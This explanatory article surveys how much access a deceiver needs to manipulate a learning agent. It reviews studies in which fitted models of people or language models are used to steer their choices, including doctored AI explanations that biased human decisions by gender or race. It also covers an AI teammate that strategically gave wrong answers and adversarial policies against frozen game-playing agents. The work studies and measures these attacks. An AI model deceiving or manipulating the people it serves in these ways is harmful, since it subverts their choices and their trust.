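# Black-box and white-box manipulation of a learning agent: how much access a deceiver needs

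## What it means to have access to a victim

In black-box manipulation, one agent exploits another while seeing only its inputs and outputs. In white-box manipulation, the exploiting agent knows, or can change, part of how its target decides or learns. A card player who studies a rival's betting over many evenings has black-box access, while someone with a copy of a poker program's weights, the numbers that determine its play, has white-box access. Researchers in computer security, reinforcement learning, game theory and psychology have asked how much a manipulator can do with black-box access and what white-box access adds. The question is harder when the target learns, because its behavior may change before the manipulator has worked it out.

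The deceiver is the manipulating agent, and the victim is its target. The victim may be a person, a program or a trained model.

### Deceiving, manipulating, learning

According to *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), psychologists broadly agree that to deceive is to foster or maintain a false belief in someone else's mind, but computer scientists have loosened this definition, partly because many of the machines they study have no beliefs as such. The paper takes a wider definition from two military strategists, Bell and Whaley, who define deception as "the distortion of perceived reality" and hold that there are only two ways to do it, showing the false and hiding the true.

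Manipulation concerns what the victim does. *Inside Deception* (Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from deception by the question a deceiver asks: what will make the target believe what I want, or what will make it do what I want? The answers can differ. Repeating a falsehood through several channels targets belief, while urgency or an appeal to ego can push a person to act against their own interest, perhaps without any false belief.

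Both senses appear in the work that supplies the central claim about black-box manipulation. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, start from the broad one: deceptive behaviour aims at causing another agent to act for the deceiver's benefit. The journal version of the same paper is stricter. There Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, define deception as deliberately causing a false belief with an ulterior motive, and they set four conditions:

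- The deceptive policy pays the deceiver at least as well as any other policy would.
- For some stretch of the interaction, the victim rates a wrong account of the deceiver at least as probable as the true one.
- The false belief leads the victim to act worse for itself than it would if it could see through the bluff.
- The deceiver models other minds to a greater depth than the victim does, which keeps the victim from noticing.

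The broad sense is the useful one for questions of access, because a deceiver with enough access can change a victim's behavior without giving it a false belief.

A learning agent maps its whole history to an action, whereas a fixed agent maps only its current input. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write a history as a sequence of actions and observations, h = a₀o₁a₁o₂…, and define an agent as a function λ from histories to probability distributions over actions. This definition covers both kinds of agent. To show the learning explicitly, they add a learning rule σ, which picks one member of a set of simpler agents after each history, and the agent then acts as that member would. For a neural network, the set might contain every possible setting of the weights, and σ might be gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting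 weights to reduce error.

*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly separates a policy π, which maps the agent's current state to a distribution over actions, from σ, which maps the history to a choice of policy. If σ returns the same π for every history, the agent is fixed. According to *Position* (2026), which argues against the practice, much deployed reinforcement learning ends up this way because the agent searches for a policy, stops learning, and is then deployed with that policy fixed.

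The line between agents that learn and agents that don't is blurry, because an agent's state can carry memory. A chatbot with frozen weights still responds to its history if it rereads the whole conversation before each reply. Abel and colleagues also prove that there are infinitely many ways to describe any agent as switching between simpler agents, so whether an agent "learns" depends partly on which simpler agents one chooses as the building blocks.

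A deceiver who can't see inside the victim has more to find out if the victim learns than if it is fixed. If there are only two possible inputs, a fixed victim has two responses to discover. But a learning victim's response in round eleven may depend on which input it received in each of the previous ten rounds, and there are 1,024 such sequences.

### A ladder of access

Access to a victim ranges widely, from watching it act to rewriting it. The table orders the kinds of access by roughly how much of the victim each one exposes.

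| The deceiver can | For example | Name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| see the victim's actions | moves in a game, the label a classifier returns | black-box |
| see the probabilities of its actions | "A 88%, B 12%" | grey-box |
| see its internal state | current estimates or beliefs, activity inside a network | white-box |
| know its learning rule | how it updates, and how fast | white-box |
| read its weights | a copy of the parameter file | white-box |
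| change its weights or its learning | edited parameters, a different learning rate | white-box |

The order of these levels of access is only rough. A deceiver may know the learning rule from a published paper but never see the victim's action probabilities. One who has stolen a copy of the weights may not know how the owner will train the model next.

Reading a victim's internals is also different from changing them. Reading helps the deceiver choose what to send, but the victim still responds as it would to anyone who sent the same thing. Changing the weights or the learning rule produces a different victim. An insider who can change the learning rate may be unable to read any of the weights. Even without permission to edit anything, every deceiver has some effect on a victim that learns, because whatever it sends becomes part of the victim's history.

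The amount of interaction is separate from the kind of access. A deceiver that watches actions for a million rounds may well learn more than one that sees probabilities for ten. Security researchers distinguish the two. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) defines separate settings for attackers that have few queries, that see only part of the output, and that see only labels. Its attacks worked on the Google Cloud Vision API, a commercial image-recognition service. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) likewise lists what an attacker can do separately from what it knows.

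### From classifiers to agents

The terms "black-box" and "white-box" came to the study of deceptive agents from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often very slightly, so that a trained model gets them wrong. Early attacks relied on knowing the model's architecture and parameters, as *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) recounts. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) removed this requirement. Its attacker does not know the number, type and size of the network's layers or the data used to train it, and can only submit inputs and read the labels the model returns.

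An attacker who can query the victim can train a substitute on its answers and develop the attack on that substitute. If the victim is a learning agent, the counterpart is a learner model fitted to records of the victim's behaviour. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) compares the victim to an oracle, a term from cryptography for something that answers any question put to it, and measures the effort an attack takes by the number of questions asked.

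Security researchers also distinguish finer levels of access. An attacker who sees only the victim's output labels learns less than one who sees probabilities, and *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* reports a hypothesis that an attacker who sees the probabilities of all the classes is only slightly weaker than a white-box one. The hypothesis is about classifiers and does not cover victims that learn. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) adds a "blind" attacker, which never queries the victim and has only some labelled data similar to the victim's training data. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), a survey, reserves "white-box" for total knowledge of the model and splits black-box attackers into non-adaptive ones, which know only how the training data are distributed, and adaptive ones, which can query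 the model. "Adaptive" describes the attacker in that survey, but in the debate about agents it usually describes the victim.

Authors disagree on where black-box access ends. Some still call an attacker black-box if it can see the victim's probabilities. Vassilev, in a presentation hosted by NIST, includes a grey-box category between black-box and white-box, and grey-box is the more convenient name for an attacker that sees probabilities.

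In the oracle picture, the victim is a fixed function. It answers a query the same way whether the query comes first or thousandth, and only the attacker learns anything. Alon and colleagues apply the same vocabulary to agents that play games with one another, where the victim may also learn. Their reference for white-box deception is HotFlip, an attack on text classifiers that Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018.

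Alon and colleagues argue that manipulating behaviour requires access to the victim's decision-making, and that this access comes in degrees. A black-box deceiver learns how the victim's inputs map to its outputs and exploits that mapping, with no direct access to how the victim decides. A white-box deceiver learns or manipulates aspects of the decision process itself. One of their examples is an attacker who uses a neural network's weights to design an input that makes the network fail. Another is opponent shaping, in which one learner interferes with what another learns. They class this as direct manipulation because it alters the gradients that drive the victim's learning. They themselves focus on indirect manipulation, which targets what the victim perceives. For example, a buyer pretends to want an item it has no use for, so the seller forms a false belief about the buyer's tastes and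 offers the item the buyer really wants at a lower price.

This use of "white-box" is broader than the one in computer security. Alon and colleagues count the buyer's access as white-box because it has a good model of how the seller reasons, even though it can't observe that reasoning directly. In their simulations, the deceiver also knows exactly how much randomness there is in the victim's choices. The distinction between black-box and white-box is a little blurred, since a black-box deceiver that watches for long enough may also learn something about how its victim decides. The rewritten section on deception in the journal version omits the black-box and white-box passage, so the claim is best read in the preprint.

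### The three premises

Alon and colleagues describe what black-box deception "typically assumes". They cite no source for the generalisation. Their sentence unpacks into three premises.

1. The victim does not adapt to the deceiver. While the deceiver studies it, the victim goes on answering the same input in the same way. In the notation above, a single policy π holds across every history that the deceiver brings about.
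2. Enough interaction is available. The deceiver gets as many rounds as it needs to learn the part of the mapping that it means to exploit.
3. Probing does not alter the victim. Probing is interaction whose purpose is to learn how the victim responds, and the example Alon and colleagues give of its going wrong is a victim that gets irritated.

Adaptation and irritation both make the victim's response depend on what came before, but they have different causes. An adapting victim changes because it learns from its payoffs, whereas an irritated one reacts to how the deceiver has treated it and may quit without having learned a better way to play.

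The premise about probing also limits the premise about quantity, because rounds after the victim changes no longer give the deceiver information about the victim it set out to study. The original sentence combines the two premises into one condition, that the deceiver must be able to interact enough without causing the victim to alter its behaviour.

### An illustration with two options

A made-up case shows what each kind of access is worth. A victim chooses every round between option A and option B. Option B always pays 0.6, and the victim knows it. For A it keeps an estimate V, which starts at 0.2. After each round the victim sees what both options paid, including the one it passed over, and updates:

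V ← V + a(r − V)

Here r is the reward from A in that round and a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The victim takes A when V is above 0.6 and B otherwise.

The deceiver sets A's reward, anywhere from 0 to 1. It gains when the victim chooses A in a round where that reward is 0, which we call a sting. To set up a sting, it uses bait, meaning rounds in which A's reward is 1. The deceiver loses nothing by offering bait as long as the victim is still choosing B.

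| Rounds of bait so far | V if a = 0.5 | V if a = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

The fast learner switches to A after two rounds of bait, and the slow learner switches after seven. After one round, the fast learner is at exactly 0.6 and stays with B.

**Seeing actions.** The deceiver watches the victim take B, then B again, then A. It now knows that two rounds of bait were enough, but it does not know why. With a starting value V₀, a switch after exactly two rounds requires

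(1 − V₀)(1 − a)² < 0.4 ≤ (1 − V₀)(1 − a)

and many pairs satisfy this. If V₀ is 0.2, any a from just under 0.3 up to 0.5 will do. So will V₀ = 0 with a = 0.6, or V₀ = 0.5 with a = 0.2.

The difference matters for the deceiver's next moves. Suppose that after the two rounds of bait it alternates stings and bait, starting with a sting. Against the victim with V₀ = 0.2 and a = 0.5, this works forever. V ends up alternating between about 0.67 and 0.33, so the victim takes A whenever A pays nothing and goes back to B whenever A pays 1. It averages 0.3 a round, when B alone would have given it 0.6. Against the victim with V₀ = 0.5 and a = 0.2, the same schedule works three times and then fails, because V no longer climbs back above 0.6. The two victims had behaved identically up to the first sting. The deceiver can learn something about a from the failure, and more rounds would narrow the possibilities,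 though testing would use up those rounds.

**Seeing action probabilities.** For this rung the victim needs some randomness. Let it choose by the softmax rule, which Alon and colleagues also use: the log-odds of taking A are (V − 0.6)/T, where the temperature T sets how random the choice is. With T = 0.1 the victim starts with a 1.8% chance of taking A. After one round of bait the chance is 50% if a = 0.5 and about 4% if a = 0.1, so a single round separates the fast learner from the slow one. If the deceiver knows the form of both rules and sees the log-odds L₀, L₁ and L₂ before, between and after two rounds of bait, it can get the learning rate from

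(L₂ − L₁)/(L₁ − L₀) = 1 − a

and then solve for the starting value and the temperature too.

**Seeing internal state.** The deceiver reads V directly. With the original victim, which has no randomness, it therefore knows in every round whether the next choice will be A and can time a sting without guessing. It can predict how far another round will move V only by extrapolating from the changes it has already seen.

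**Knowing the learning rule.** Now the deceiver knows the formula and the value of a but not V₀, which it hardly needs. If a = 0.5, two rounds of bait raise V to at least 0.75 from any starting value between 0 and 1. If a = 0.1, nine rounds are always enough, compared with the seven it would need if it knew the victim started at 0.2.

A deceiver that can read the weights of this small victim knows V, a and the 0.6, so it can plan its whole schedule before the first round, without probing. For the fast learner, it plans two rounds of bait and then strict alternation between sting and bait. Strict alternation would soon fail against the slow learner, so there it plans seven rounds of bait, a sting, and then one or two rounds of bait before each further sting.

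A deceiver that can change the victim's weights can set V to 0.9 and skip the bait. If it can change the learning, it can do better by giving the fast learner two rounds of bait and then setting a to 0. V then stays at 0.8, and the victim takes A in every later round, whatever A pays. A deceiver that controls only the payoffs can't do this while a is above 0, because V will fall below 0.6 if A pays nothing for long enough.

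The example also shows that a deceiver watching from outside can mistake a victim for a fixed agent because nothing has yet given the victim a reason to change. If A keeps giving a reward of 1, the fast learner takes A from the third round onwards, just as an agent that could only take A would. Abel and colleagues would say it has "reached" the simpler agent that always takes A. But their definition holds only relative to an environment, and here the deceiver controls the environment. A single round in which A gives no reward sends this victim back to B.

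## Learning a victim's responses from records of its behaviour

A deceiver with only black-box access does not have to experiment on its victim if it has records of how similar victims behaved. It can fit a model to the records, find out what manipulates the model, and then try the same thing on the real victim. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this to people, whom they hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks. Their method has three steps:

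1. Fit a neural network to the choices that people made in a task under ordinary conditions. The fitted network is the learner model.
2. Train a second program to manipulate the learner model. This program is the deceiver, and Dezfouli and colleagues call it the adversary.
3. Let the adversary control the rewards, or what appears on the screen, while new people do the same task.

### Building a copy and practising on it

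The learner model is a recurrent neural network, which means that it carries an internal state from each trial to the next. On every trial it takes in the person's last action, the reward that followed, and whatever the person now sees. It updates its internal state and turns the new state into a probability for each possible next action. To fit it, Dezfouli and colleagues adjust the weights Θ so as to minimise

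L(Θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ)

where aₜⁿ is the action that person n took on trial t, and πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ) is the probability that the network had given to that action. The loss is low if the network gave high probabilities to what people went on to do.

Two of the same researchers had tried this kind of model the year before. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) argued that the popular models of choice assume a particular learning process and so may fit people badly, whereas a recurrent network is flexible enough to learn the process from the data. They fitted theirs to data from 101 people, about two thirds of whom had unipolar or bipolar depression. The networks in the manipulation experiments are tiny by current standards. According to the supplementary information, the network that imitates people has ten units in the first task, eight in the second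 and three in the third.

Training the adversary directly on people would be possible in principle but slow, because it needs a great deal of practice. For the first task, the researchers trained it under 18 different settings, for up to 900,000 steps each, and scored the candidates over 2,000 simulated games. The learner model makes this much practice possible, and building it requires only records of people doing the task normally, which may already exist.

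The adversary learns by reinforcement learning, so it has its own reward, separate from the victim's. The victim's reward is the smiley face or money that the task gives. The adversary is rewarded when the victim's behaviour meets the adversary's objective. A budget limits how the adversary can assign the victim's rewards, because otherwise it could reward one action and never the other.

Dezfouli and colleagues built two kinds of adversary. A closed-loop adversary reads the learner model's internal state on every trial, so its next action depends on what the victim has done so far. When a real person plays, the learner model no longer chooses actions. It updates its state from the person's choices and rewards, and the adversary uses that state to set the next reward. An open-loop adversary has no access to the victim's actions or the learner model's state. During training it receives only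 its score, and in the experiment it presents a sequence that does not depend on the person's responses.

### Three experiments on people

The first experiment used a bandit task, in which a person repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. People chose between two squares on a screen over 100 trials. Each choice earned either a cent, shown by a smiley face, or nothing, shown by a sad face, and people saw only the result for the square they had picked. Before each choice, the closed-loop adversary decided for each square whether picking it would earn the cent. Its aim was to make people pick one of the squares, the target, as often as possible, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task.

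Dezfouli and colleagues first tried this on 1,000 simulated Q-learners, simple algorithms that estimate what each option is worth and revise that estimate after each reward. The adversary got the Q-learners to choose the target on 73.4% of trials, although nothing in its design specified that the victims were Q-learners. It scored 73.8% against the learner model fitted to them, so the model behaved very much like the Q-learners themselves.

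The researchers fitted the learner model for people to existing records of 484 participants, then ran the adversary on 157 new ones. The new participants chose the target on 70% of trials, compared with the 50% one might expect when both squares have equal numbers of rewards. The adversary did better against the learner model, reaching 76.4%. The researchers suggest that the people in the records may have differed from those in the test.

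Much of the effect comes from placing rewards where the person is unlikely to see them. If a person has an 80% chance of picking the target square on a trial, a reward on the other square has only a 20% chance of being seen. If the adversary places all 25 of the other square's rewards on trials like this, the person will see about five of them. If it places the target's 25 rewards on similar trials, the person will see about 20. Both squares are assigned the same number of rewards, but the person receives about four times as many from the target.

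In simulations against the human learner model, the adversary started with an unbroken run of rewards on the target. Once the model had settled on the target, the adversary used up rewards on the other square and rewarded the target less often to save some rewards for later. After the model chose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often again. One simulated player tended to try the other square, get nothing, and go straight back to the target. The adversary exploited this by putting a reward on the other square immediately after each such visit, when the player was about to leave it.

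The second experiment was a go/no-go task, which measures how well people can hold back a response. Over 350 trials, people had to press the space bar when they saw one shape and not press it when they saw another. The first shape appeared on 90% of trials. The adversary's goal was to cause mistakes, and it could change only the order of the shapes, not the number of each. It was open-loop, meaning it received no information about how the person was doing.

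Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order, then tested an adversary's ordering on 139 others. These people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 under random order. The researchers admit that the increase may look modest, but the task gives an adversary very little scope to influence people. They also included only people who made fewer than 32 errors, in both the records and the test, so the result concerns reasonably careful players. The adversary shifted the no-go trials towards the end, where people in the records had made errors more often. It did not put them all there, probably because people need to stay alert only briefly when the hard trials come together.

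In the third task, the multi-round trust task, an investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and gives any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee sends back as much of it as it likes. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee, which could repay 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of what it had received. The records came from 232 people whose trustee had repaid at random, and those people generally invested more after a generous repayment. A greedy trustee therefore has to repay enough to attract investment while keeping as much as it can.

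The researchers trained one adversary to maximise its own earnings, and 209 people played against it. It earned significantly more than the random trustee had. It began with high repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it sent back up to 75% to encourage them.

A further 155 people played against an adversary whose objective was to equalise the two players' totals. It left a smaller gap between them than either the random or the greedy trustee. An even split is possible only if the investor hands over enough. If the investor hands over 10 units, the trustee gets 30 and can return 10, leaving each with 20. But if the investor hands over only 4, they keep 16 while the trustee has at most 12, and no repayment can close the gap. So this adversary also started with generous repayments, to raise investments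 to a level that allowed an even split. The same method can therefore push people towards an outcome that many of them would welcome.

### White-box access to a copy

The adversary had black-box access to the people and white-box access to the learner model, which copied their behaviour. In the bandit and trust tasks, it read the model's internal state and action probabilities on every trial. The numbers in that internal state do not need to correspond to anything in a person's head, as long as they predict what the person will do next.

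If the premise that the victim does not adapt to the deceiver means that the victim follows a single policy π whatever has happened so far, then it was false of almost everyone in the bandit task. People were learning throughout, and the manipulation still worked. The people in the records had also been learning, and the network fitted to their behaviour captured how choices change after people receive or miss a reward. It therefore models the whole function from histories to actions, λ in the notation for learning agents. The adversary depended on this learning, since it could not have used rewards to influence someone who ignored them.

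So a victim can adapt and still be predictable, if it adapts in the way that the records show. For this kind of deceiver, the first premise should therefore be that the victim's way of responding to its history stays the same, however much its choices change. Adaptation that the records don't show is a bigger threat to the deceiver. The 484 people whose choices trained the bandit model had not played against an adversary of this kind. A person who had lost to one several times, or who knew what it was after, might respond to rewards quite differently, and we can't tell from these experiments how long the manipulation would keep working on such a person.

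The method also changes where the other two premises apply. The deceiver still needs plenty of interaction data, but the data can come from other people. At 100 trials each, 484 people supply 48,400 choices, none of them made by the person about to be manipulated. The deceiver doesn't have to probe that person and risk irritating them. Its later behaviour could still irritate them, for example when a generous trustee suddenly stops repaying.

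The go/no-go adversary needed the least access. It relied only on records of other people and did not observe its victim, even during the manipulation. This is close to the "blind" attacker in the literature on classifiers.

### What a wrong copy costs

A copy is useful to the deceiver only if it resembles the victim. Dezfouli and colleagues showed this by swapping the two adversaries from the bandit task, so that the one trained to manipulate people faced Q-learners and the one trained to manipulate Q-learners faced people. According to their supplementary information, they ran the swap in simulation, using the learner models in place of both kinds of victim. The table gives the percentage of target choices.

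| Adversary trained to manipulate | Against the model of Q-learners | Against the model of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| people | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Since 50% means no effect, an adversary used on the wrong kind of victim loses most of its power. The two adversaries had learned different tactics. Against Q-learners, a few target rewards in the first half were enough to keep the chance of a target choice at 70 to 80%, as long as the other square gave no rewards in that period. The adversary then had to use up the other square's rewards towards the end, and it gave more target rewards at the same time to cancel their effect. Against people, the adversary opened with a solid run of target rewards and spent the rest of the task maintaining the preference.

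The bandit task comes from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). "Choice architecture" is the economist Richard Thaler's term for using psychological insights to nudge people's choices. Dan and Loewenstein define "choice engineering" as the use of quantitative models for the same purpose. A choice architect who knows that first impressions count for a lot might put all the target option's rewards at the start and all the other option's at the end. A choice engineer can use a numerical model to search for the best schedule among the about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place 25 rewards on each of two options over 100 trials.

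In their simulations, with a Q-learner as the victim, the architect's schedule produced 55% target choices and the engineer's produced 64%. An engineer who optimised the schedule for a different model of human choice, CATIE, got only 53% and would have done better to follow the simple rule about first impressions. They repeated the comparison with dynamic schedules, which set each reward based on the victim's choices so far. Observing those choices raised the engineer's result from 64% to 70% with the correct model, but didn't help with the wrong one, which reached 52%.

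Dan and Loewenstein also announced a competition to find out which approach works better on people. Anyone could submit a static schedule or a program that allocates rewards as the session goes on. To help entrants who wanted to fit a model, the organisers released records of more than 500 people, as they describe in *Model Calibration (prior to the competition)*. They then tested the entries on 3,521 Mechanical Turk workers.

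The idea for the winning entry came from watching people in the lab rather than from a fitted model of learning. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by a member of the winning team, explains that colleagues trying out draft schedules kept saying they had figured out the logic. The team guessed that people like to feel they understand a pattern, whether or not it brings rewards, and built a program on that guess called "Regularity as Carrot and Stick" (RaCaS). It places the target's rewards at regular intervals that lengthen as the person sticks with the target. If the person switches to the other option, the pattern temporarily becomes unpredictable. People chose the target on 69.8% of trials, more than with any other entry. The team's best static schedule, which relied on early rewards and on hiding the other option's rewards, reached about 64%.

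That 69.8% is almost the same as the 70% that Dezfouli and colleagues got with a fitted network and the same reward budget. The two methods were tested in separate experiments on different people, so we can't tell from the figures which is stronger. But the results suggest that a deceiver can do about as well with one good idea about how people think as with hundreds of recorded sessions, though the winning team had to experiment somewhat on colleagues to find and tune the idea.

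*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision making* (2025) concludes that models of decision-making based only on reward learning may be incomplete, because people seem to value regularity for its own sake. A Q-learner has no such preference, so an engineer who models the victim as a Q-learner would not think to exploit it. A recurrent network could in principle learn the preference from data, but only if the records include people who encountered regular patterns of reward and responded to them.

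### Behaviour outside the records

The difficulty with regular patterns is an example of a general problem that Dezfouli and colleagues raise themselves. They fit the learner model to people's behaviour under ordinary conditions, then use it to predict behaviour under adversarial ones. If the adversary pushes the model into situations that no recorded person was in, the model's predictions will be poor. Statisticians call this change in inputs covariate shift, and reinforcement learning researchers call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error.

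The adversary's training makes this worse, because it rewards whatever makes the learner model misbehave. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that investors will hand over everything they have after some unusual sequence of repayments. An adversary trained to maximise profit will learn to produce that sequence, which will then fail on real investors. This may explain some of the drop from 76.4% against the model to 70% against people, although the researchers point to differences between the two groups of people.

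Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly to limit the problem. They also describe a fuller remedy, which is to run the adversary on people, refit the learner model to their behaviour, and repeat until the manipulation works. They conjecture that this process will often converge. However, it would lose some of the advantage of using records, because each repetition requires new people and exposes them to a manipulation that doesn't yet work properly.

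A deceiver can also put unusual inputs into the records from the start. Li and Yin (2024) did something like this in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a study of people who make decisions with the help of an AI model. The AI gives a recommendation and an explanation that lists how much each feature of the case counted for or against that recommendation. The four tasks were to judge from a short profile whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, to judge whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, to spot biased text, and to spot toxic text. Li and Yin wanted to steer people's decisions by changing only the explanations.

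The researchers first collected decisions from 272 people across the four tasks. Some people saw explanations from the standard methods LIME and SHAP, and others saw versions in which the researchers had randomly deleted or exaggerated the weight of some features. The researchers then fitted a small network to predict a person's decision from the case x, the AI's recommendation y and the explanation e. It predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task.

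To manipulate someone, Li and Yin start from a random explanation and adjust it by gradient descent until their network model of the person predicts the decision they want. A penalty keeps the explanation consistent with the AI's recommendation, which they leave unchanged. The gradient runs through the model of the person, so they need no access to the AI model being explained. This is the usual white-box attack on a classifier, applied to a model that imitates a person.

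For the income task, the manipulated explanations were meant to make people answer "above $50,000" for every man and "below" for every woman. The other tasks had similar targets based on race or political leaning. Across the tasks, 310 people saw manipulated explanations, while others got the same recommendations with ordinary explanations. The manipulated explanations made people's decisions significantly less fair, measured by how much false positive and false negative rates differed between groups. People generally noticed nothing odd about the explanations. When Li and Yin used the same method to nudge people towards better decisions, performance improved in most tasks.

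The network in this study has no memory of earlier decisions, so it could not represent any rise or fall in a person's trust in the AI over the 15 cases they judged. The manipulation still worked, even with a model that got up to a third of decisions wrong. A deceiver that only needs to sway many separate decisions can apparently use a much cruder model of its victim than one that has to plan 100 trials ahead.

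### Reading the copy

Anyone can inspect the network used as the learner model, so it can also help people detect manipulation. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) fitted recurrent networks with only four units to choices in the bandit and go/no-go tasks. Networks this small make it practical to map how the network's preference changes under a given input. If the input stays the same, the preference drifts towards a value, called a fixed point, and stays there.

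In the bandit task, George and colleagues examined the fixed point for going unrewarded, which is where a person's preference settles if their choices keep going unrewarded. It moved from −0.24 under ordinary conditions to +1.11 under an adversary. On a log-odds scale, this raises the probability of choosing one of the options from 44% to 75%. In the go/no-go task, the fixed point for no-go trials also changed sign, from −2.81 to +1.32. George and colleagues conclude that adversaries work by reshaping the whole pattern of a person's responses rather than by nudging one choice at a time.

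On this basis, they propose an audit that would fit a small network to each user's behaviour on a platform, work out the network's fixed point, and flag users whose fixed point lies outside the normal range. However, a network fitted to a manipulated person learns only from what the adversary let that person experience, so an unusual fixed point may reflect an unusual run of rewards even if the way the person learns has not changed.

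The same paper claims that susceptibility is predictable. A person's fixed point before any manipulation correlated with how far the adversary moved them (r = −0.60), and the 36% who resisted had started out close to indifferent between the options. If susceptibility means the shift away from the starting value, noise in the starting values would produce some negative correlation by itself. But if the finding holds up, a deceiver with records of individuals could use it to decide whom to target.

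### Language models as victims

Language models are convenient victims for this method because researchers can collect records of their behaviour quickly and cheaply. In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied it to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, which all date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations old. The models' weights stayed fixed, but each prompt included the earlier choices and their outcomes, so the models could still respond to their history.

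In the bandit task, the prompt described the language model as a space explorer looking for gold coins on planet X or planet Y. For each language model, the researchers did 200 runs of 100 trials (100 runs for GPT-4) and fitted a separate learner model and adversary. Each adversary's target was planet X.

| Model | Chose the target before | Chose the target with the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
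| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

Three of the four models were far easier to steer than the people in the original study, who reached 70%. These models explored briefly, settled on whichever planet first gave them a coin, and then rarely switched, whether or not it kept giving coins. People switched much more often after a disappointment. The adversary only had to reward planet X heavily at the start and occasionally afterwards, and it could then use up planet Y's rewards on trials when the model chose X. GPT-3.5 was less rigid and began to try the other planet once the target's rewards had run out, which is probably why its adversary did no better than the one for people.

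The high figures may also have arisen because Zhang and colleagues manipulated the same model they had recorded, so there was no difference between populations to weaken the copy. Dezfouli and colleagues, by contrast, tested their adversary on people who were not in the records.

The models ranked differently in the trust task. GPT-3.5, the hardest to steer in the bandit task, lost the most. It kept investing despite poor repayments, and the profit-seeking adversary took an average of 377 units from it, out of a possible 600, compared with 273 from people. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 rarely invested more than half their money, even after generous repayments, and finished ahead of their adversaries. Gemini-1.5 also finished slightly ahead, with 224 units to the adversary's 205. Because GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 were so cautious, they also earned little with the adversary that was trying to be fair.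 How easily a model can be exploited seems to depend heavily on the task, so a result from one task is a poor guide to another.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) also finds clear regularities in how language models play a two-armed bandit, but interprets them cautiously. In its fitted model of choice, the parameter that governs randomness reached its upper limit. This could mean that the language models are too deterministic, or that the fitted model has the wrong form. The paper recommends tasks in which the payoffs change over time, since a language model that sticks to one option may behave differently when doing so is no longer advantageous.

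*Learning to Lie* (2025) tests a different kind of attack, in which an AI member of a team chooses when to give wrong answers while the other members decide how much influence each member should have. Two versions of the attack lowered the scores of human teams, and the effect was statistically significant for the version that used a machine-learning model. The researchers then replayed the same sequences of right and wrong answers to language models and asked them to allocate the influence. The attacks hurt the language models' performance too. The most vulnerable were o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason step by step before they answer, even though DeepSeek-R1 was the best at the task overall. Because the sequences came from games with people, the attack was in effect open-loop and had not been adjusted to the language models. A deceiver that can query a language model as often as it likes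 could train directly against that model, without first building a copy of it.

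## Training against a frozen victim, and what retraining changes

Researchers who attack game-playing programs usually train the deceiver against a frozen victim, one whose weights do not change while the deceiver learns. The training produces an adversarial policy, a way of playing that makes one particular opponent fail but may be useless against any other.

### The victim as part of the environment

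Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, explain why freezing the victim makes the deceiver's problem an ordinary one. In a two-player game, the next state s′ depends on the current state s, the deceiver's action a and the victim's action b. Write T(s′ | s, a, b) for its probability. A frozen victim picks b from a fixed distribution π(b | s), so from the deceiver's side the game follows the rule

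T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The victim's action no longer appears on the left. T′ is fixed, so the victim is now part of the deceiver's environment. The deceiver does not know T′, because it does not know π, but reinforcement learning was designed for environments with unknown rules. The deceiver tries actions, sees which ones lead to reward, and does more of those. If the victim were learning at the same time, π and T′ would change, and what the deceiver learned from its early games would soon be out of date.

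Gleave and colleagues give a practical reason for assuming a frozen victim. Developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults. The attacker can sample as many of the victim's actions as it wants, but it sees no probabilities, weights or internal activity. This is black-box access, and the setup meets the premises about adaptation and quantity because the victim is frozen and the samples are unlimited.

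### Robots that win by falling over

The victims were simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play, in which a program improves by playing against versions of itself or its training partner. That training took between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

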